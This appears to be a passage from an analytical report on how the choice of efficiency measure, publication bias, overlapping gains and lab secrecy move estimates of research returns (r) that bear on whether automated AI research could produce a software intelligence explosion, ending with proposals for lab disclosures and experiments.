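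Poor tuning can also put the new methods at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned its optimisers on small models and extrapolated the settings to models of up to 720 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues report that the speedups it measured also shrank with scale. They worked out rules for changing the settings as a model grows, and with these rules three of the newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

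If an analyst spreads the gain from a new optimiser over five years, a factor of 2 adds 0.16 to r, a factor of 1.4 adds 0.08 and a factor of 1.1 adds 0.02. Publication bias clearly raises r, but the retests disagree about how much, even for the same kind of method. This bias affects only estimates that add up published gains. A curve fitted to complete models reflects what their methods actually achieved, even if the original papers exaggerated the gains.

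### Gains that do not multiply

Multiplying accurate individual gains can still give the wrong total. In Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured total gain was 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, adding the separate gains overstates the total by about half. This error is proportional to the gains, so it doesn't cancel out, and the estimated r is too high by the same proportion.

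The overlap was much larger for four changes that developers adopted after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but together they saved only a factor of 1.33. This comparison is less certain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7, which would reduce the overstatement, measured as a ratio of logarithms, from a factor of 4.4 to about 1.3.

Patel and Han combined the training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better methods raised efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year and better text by a factor of 1.51. These multiply to 1.87, but the two together raised efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

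| Combined changes | Product of separate gains | Measured together | r from the product | r measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, 2012–2023 | 21.7 | 7.9 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Four Transformer changes, 2017–2023 | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Methods and text, gain per year, 2019–2025 | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The values of r use staff growth of 0.86 and cover only the listed changes at small scale, so they aren't estimates for the whole field. Patel and Han describe improvements in methods and text as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But that fit covers all 49 combinations of methods and text, while the joint growth rate depends only on the oldest and newest combinations. An additive model can fit most of the combinations well and still overestimate how well the newest one performs.

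In all three cases, multiplying separate gains makes r too high. Researchers know the size of this effect better than that of most selection effects, because they can measure it by training one more model. So far they have done so only with small models. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 already includes a correction for the overlap, so reducing it again would count the overlap twice.

### Improvements that laboratories keep to themselves

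Lists of published gains also leave out those that laboratories keep secret, which biases r downwards. Mertens and colleagues find that, when training smaller models, the most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the least efficient. They attribute such differences to proprietary techniques, which can include better datasets, stronger models to learn from and good engineering. Proprietary techniques mattered much less among the best-performing models, where compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

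Secrecy lowers the estimate of r only when the gap between secret and public methods widens. If a laboratory's unpublished methods always make it three times as efficient as public methods would, its efficiency and public efficiency grow at the same rate, so the estimate doesn't change. But if efficiency grows by one log point a year and laboratories publish only half of each year's gain, a list of published improvements would give an r of 0.58 instead of 1.16. Mertens and colleagues assume that each developer's advantage is constant over time, so their results cannot show whether the gap has widened.

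Gundlach and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how much could be missing. Their reconstruction from known innovations implies 0.74 log points a year, compared with 0.99 in Ho and colleagues' fitted curve. If secret improvements explained the whole difference, including them would raise r by 0.29. But Gundlach and colleagues also suggest better data, better tokenization and errors in their extrapolation as explanations, so the share due to secrecy could be much smaller.

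Secrecy can also make r too high when an estimate measures research input by counting published papers. If researchers at a laboratory stop publishing, their work no longer counts as input, but their discoveries still improve the models used to measure output. Counting staff instead of papers avoids this problem.

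## How far r moves when only the progress measure changes

All of these biases affect r only through the annual growth rate of efficiency, so dividing each published rate by the same growth rate of research input isolates the effect of the progress measure. The table gives the results for two definitions of research input, staff at the leading laboratories, which grows by 0.86 log points a year, and staff plus experiment compute, which grows by 1.15.

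| Measure of progress | Log points a year | r, staff only (0.86) | r, staff and experiment compute (1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent component of pretraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining at a fixed small scale, 1.5 times a year | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, halving every 16 months | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Pretraining at fixed 2023 frontier compute | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, halving every 9 months | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
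| Language-model loss, halving every 8.4 months | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Inference compute on GPQA, 3.2 times a year | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| All training, 3.5 times a year | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| All training, 6 times a year | 1.79 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| All training, 10 times a year | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| MIRI's catch-up rate, 16 times a year | 2.77 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| MIRI's catch-up rate, 60 times a year | 4.09 | 4.76 | 3.56 |

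With staff growth held constant, the highest r is about 45 times the lowest. r equals one when efficiency grows 2.4-fold a year in the first column and 3.2-fold in the second. The nine-month ImageNet rate and the language-model rate lie between those values, so both give an r above one with the first column's research input and below one with the second's.

This is a sensitivity exercise, and no row estimates r for a particular period. The ImageNet and pretraining rates mostly describe years before the staff figure begins, when research input grew more slowly. The number of people publishing on image recognition grew by about 0.64 log points a year from 2012 to 2022. Dividing by that figure instead raises the two ImageNet values from 0.60 and 1.07 to 0.81 and 1.44. The older rows are therefore probably too low compared with the newer ones. Most rows also measure training efficiency, for which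 the threshold need not be 1.

The threshold for r in the second column may be higher than one, because the column's 1.15 gives about two thirds of the weight to experiment compute, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if research effort is compute and labour multiplied together, each raised to a fixed power, then r times labour's exponent must exceed one. With an exponent of one third, r must exceed three, which it does only in the last row of the second column. If labour can replace experiments more easily than this, the threshold returns to one. If labour replaces them less easily, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas get harder to find.

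### Tadepalli's average of four rates

Tadepalli's efficiency rate of 0.92 is an average of four rows in the table. He gives half the weight to the GPQA rate, because it measures inference efficiency, and a sixth each to the language-model rate, the nine-month ImageNet rate and the scale-independent component:

0.5 × 1.17 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92

The training rates add about a decade of data and direct measurements of compute, but the average depends heavily on which sources it includes:

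| Sources and weights | Log points a year | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| All four, as published | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Without the 0.09, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| With 0.74 (fixed 2023 compute) in place of the 0.09 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| The three training rates, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| The GPQA rate alone | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| All four, geometric average with the published weights | 0.71 | 0.83 |

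There is a good case for replacing the 0.09, because it doesn't match progress at any fixed level of compute. Replacing it raises r_E from just above 1 to about 1.2. The 0.78 is a less natural estimate of r_E because it leaves out the only source on inference.

The last row changes only the type of average. Tadepalli averages the rates themselves because a standard pool of their logarithms would also weight each source by its precision, and nobody has published an error range for the 0.09. The missing error range is a reason to avoid precision weights, but it has no bearing on whether an arithmetic or a geometric average is better. When one source's rate is a tenth of the others, the type of average alone can move r_E across the threshold.

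Tadepalli draws the efficiency rate from a distribution whose width is the average of the sources' own errors, so disagreement between sources does not widen it. Its 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes both the 0.09 that went into the average and the tenfold annual rate. If each draw instead picked one of the four sources at random, using his weights, and then applied that source's own error, r_E would exceed one in about 57% of draws, almost the same as his 56%. But r_E would be close to 0.1 in a sixth of the draws.

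### How much the efficiency rate matters

To find out which input matters most, Tadepalli treats each simulated outcome as 1 if an explosion occurs and 0 if it does not. He then calculates how much of the variance in that outcome would disappear, on average, if one input were known exactly:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average variance once the input is known) / (total variance)

The efficiency rate explains 45%. The other inputs, which include the growth of research input, the spread of task lengths and the ease of substituting one task for another, together explain 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs. For instance, whether efficiency growth of 0.9 is fast enough depends on how fast research input grows.

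When the simulation's draws are split by efficiency rate, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Under the distribution he uses, the slowest fifth has rates below about 0.66 log points a year and the fastest fifth has rates above about 1.29. The first three rows of the main table fall in the slowest group and the last four in the fastest. Changing only which published measure is used can therefore move the model's result from almost certain slowdown to likely explosion.

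These shares depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose. His range for efficiency leaves out much of the disagreement between sources, so its 45% share may be too low. His range for the growth of research input is 0.64 to 1.15. Throughout that range, r_E is below one if efficiency grows more slowly than 1.9-fold a year and above one if it grows faster than 3.2-fold. Between those rates, even a perfect measurement of efficiency would not settle whether r_E is above or below one.

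### Reworking a calibration

The efficiency rate also determines the 15% rise in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requires for self-sustaining acceleration. If each log point of efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, as the paper assumes, the required rise is:

growth of research input / (6.5 × growth of efficiency)

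When efficiency and research input both triple each year, this is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The paper's 9% estimate of the actual rise comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies had not then shown a clear productivity gain for engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Because 9% is less than 15%, the paper concludes that acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, although it predicts that the effect of each point will grow.

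The next table replaces the threefold efficiency rate with other rates. The middle column keeps the response of 6.5, and the last column applies a consistency check explained below.

| Annual growth of efficiency | Required rise per point, response fixed at 6.5 | Required rise per point, index growth fixed at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | 34% |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 19% |
| 3 times | 15% | 17% |
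| 3.5 times | 13% | 16% |
| 6 times | 9% | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% | 12% |
| 60 times | 4% | 10% |

If the estimated rise in productivity is held fixed, the data imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun only if efficiency grows at least about sevenfold a year. At the 2.5-fold growth the paper cites for frontier-scale pretraining, acceleration would require an 18% rise in productivity, twice the estimate. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth, it would require a 7% rise, which is below the estimate.

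Whether this substitution is fair depends on what else changes with the efficiency rate. If algorithms and compute affect the index equally, the index should rise each year by 6.5 times the combined log growth of efficiency and training compute. With efficiency growing tenfold a year and compute 4.5-fold, that is about 25 points a year, but the index has risen by only about 13 to 16. So the tenfold rate, the compute growth and the response of 6.5 can't all be right for the same period.

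The last column keeps the index's rise at 15 points a year and compute growth at 4.5-fold, and lowers the response to fit. When efficiency grows faster, software then accounts for a larger share of the same rise, so the requirement falls much more slowly. It stays above 9% even when efficiency grows 60-fold.

The tenfold rate fits a response of 6.5 if training compute has hardly grown, because 15/6.5 is 2.31 log points, or about a factor of ten. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If so, the 7% requirement could be right for recent models. The reversal therefore depends on how much training compute labs have used since 2024, which they rarely disclose.

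Growth in research input also has to be measured over the same period as efficiency growth. The paper's threefold growth suits an efficiency rate estimated in 2024, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use averaged 5% of research spending, that pace would raise the growth of total research input from 1.10 to about 1.50 log points a year. The requirement at tenfold efficiency growth would then be 10% instead of 7%, and the verdict would change back.

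Growth also has to be steady for r to equal the simple ratio. If efficiency growth is itself speeding up, the law of motion gives:

r = (g_A + h/β) / g_I

Here h is the proportional rate at which g_A is rising. If β is 1, research input triples each year, and efficiency growth rises from threefold to tenfold a year over two years, then r at the end of the two years would be about 2.4, compared with 2.1 from the simple ratio. Using a recent, faster rate in the simple formula would therefore underestimate r.

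The 9% is probably too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate and cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2% to 4% a point. Labour is also only part of research effort. If it has a weight of one third, roughly the share of salaries in the cost of training models, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort by 59%, or 3% a point. None of the efficiency rates in the table lowers the requirement that far.

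The paper's budget argument provides another way to estimate the rise in total research effort. The paper estimates that one more index point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, which is unpublished, gives the rise in total effort. Laboratories would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI to meet the 15% requirement, and a quarter to a half to meet the 7% requirement. The 15% to 30% range is rough because it combines results from two studies of different tasks and model generations.

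### Differences of definition and errors of estimation

Some of the spread in r would remain even with perfect data, because the measures describe different quantities. For example, the r of 0.47 for pretraining at a fixed small scale and the r of 0.86 at 2023 frontier compute could both be correct. A rate for pretraining leaves out gains that a rate for all training includes, and a catch-up rate includes help from other developers' models.

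Other differences come mostly from estimation error. The two ImageNet rates measure nearly the same thing, so better data should bring them closer together. The estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year are both meant to cover all training, but one comes from a regression on time horizons and the other from judgement.

The sources' error ranges show how much uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. The next table converts these ranges to r, using staff growth of 0.86.

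| Measure | Central r | r at the ends of the range | Type of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 9 months | 1.07 | 0.38–2.72 | 95% |
| Language-model loss | 1.15 | 0.68–2.15 | 95% |
| Inference compute on GPQA | 1.36 | 0.50–2.22 | 90% |
| All training, 3.5 times a year | 1.48 | 0.78–4.20 | 95% |
| All training, 10 times a year | 2.68 | 0.81–4.55 | 80% |

Every range includes r = 1, and the upper end is three to seven times the lower. Excluding the 0.09 and MIRI's catch-up rates, the central values in the main table run from 0.47 to 2.68, a factor of almost six. Choosing a definition would therefore remove much of the disagreement, but it would not show whether r is above or below 1. The ranges are also incomplete, because they assume that each source's method is sound.

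A forecast for an automated laboratory with fixed hardware should use the growth rate of inference efficiency at that laboratory's scale. The rate should include gains from all kinds of training but exclude gains from copying other developers. No row in the main table meets all of these conditions. Frontier-scale pretraining comes closest on scale, GPQA on the type of compute, and the tenfold rate on the kinds of training covered.

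### Measuring gains at several scales

More data could let researchers convert one definition of progress into another, although the definitions would still differ. If researchers knew the compute-equivalent gain at every scale, they could use that one curve to calculate progress at fixed small compute, at fixed frontier compute and along the moving frontier. Epoch AI calls for experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at larger scales, with better data and later training included. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also recommends estimating efficiency at several scales, which would show whether better algorithms raise capability in the same way as extra compute.

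The range of scales measured matters more than the precision of any one comparison. Suppose researchers measure a gain at two scales one order of magnitude apart, with a typical error of 20% in each measurement, and extrapolate over another five orders of magnitude. The typical error in the extrapolated gain is about a factor of four. If the two scales are three orders of magnitude apart and only three more remain, the error falls to a factor of 1.5. For a gain that built up over five years, the typical error in r falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

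A comparison at the scale of the largest training runs requires as much compute as those runs, so only a few companies could make one, and they would have to train with an old method that they expect to perform worse. A series of runs that stops at 1/100 or 1/1,000 of that compute would be more practical and would still cover much of the range over which researchers now extrapolate.

### Records that laboratories already have

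Laboratories could supply other missing figures without new experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish the compute used for models released since 2024, including compute for later training, and report how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI. It also recommends that they report staff numbers by role and seniority, because total headcount includes many people who do no research.

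Total research spending could also be used to estimate research input, but only if it is adjusted for prices. If spending triples in a year and the average price of inputs falls by 10%, real input grows 3.3-fold, or 1.20 log points instead of 1.10. If efficiency grows tenfold, this adjustment lowers r from 2.1 to 1.9. No standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while salaries do not, so the paper suggests that laboratories construct their own.

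Without such records, Whitfill and Wu used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour and compute replace each other. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories had responded by using far more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above one means that more labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. When they instead assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot replace compute at all. In their theory, an r above one is enough for a software explosion under the first estimate, but under the second an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find.

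The second result depends on a ratio of research compute to training compute that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute for a large training run. With a constant ratio, that number is the same for every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the input they were trying to study. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

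The ratio of other research compute to final training compute is uncertain even for one company in one year. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs implies a ratio of nine to one, while the press report implies one to three. The two figures may count unreleased models and unsuccessful runs differently. OpenAI's accounts could resolve the discrepancy, and several years of them would show whether the ratio has changed.

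Chan and colleagues argue that governments should consider requiring companies to report these figures in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. They point out that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. Without a standard form, a laboratory could choose whichever efficiency measure suited it. A report would be useful for estimating r only if it specified the task, the required performance, the scale of training and the method of comparison. Laboratories could also measure inference efficiency directly, rather than infer it from prices, by recording how much compute successive models need to complete the same research tasks.

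### Experiments on research itself

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates of r fall on both sides of one, propose experiments on the causes of progress. One would train models with controlled combinations of data and algorithms to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Another would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare their progress. They also want tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If so, automated researchers could make do with less hardware.

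Giving research teams random budgets would help show which threshold applies to r. If compute has an exponent of two thirds, labour has one third, and parallel work causes no duplication, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 26%, and doubling their compute would speed it up by 59%. If labour and compute could not replace each other at all, doubling whichever was not in short supply would not speed up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI agents in place of some human teams to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, though their answers would be guesses.

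METR has run one experiment that measures effort and progress on the same task. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Based on interviews with contributors, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This result comes from a single run on a narrow task. If the pattern holds more widely, an r estimated from human research would be too high for these agents, whichever measure of efficiency was the numerator.
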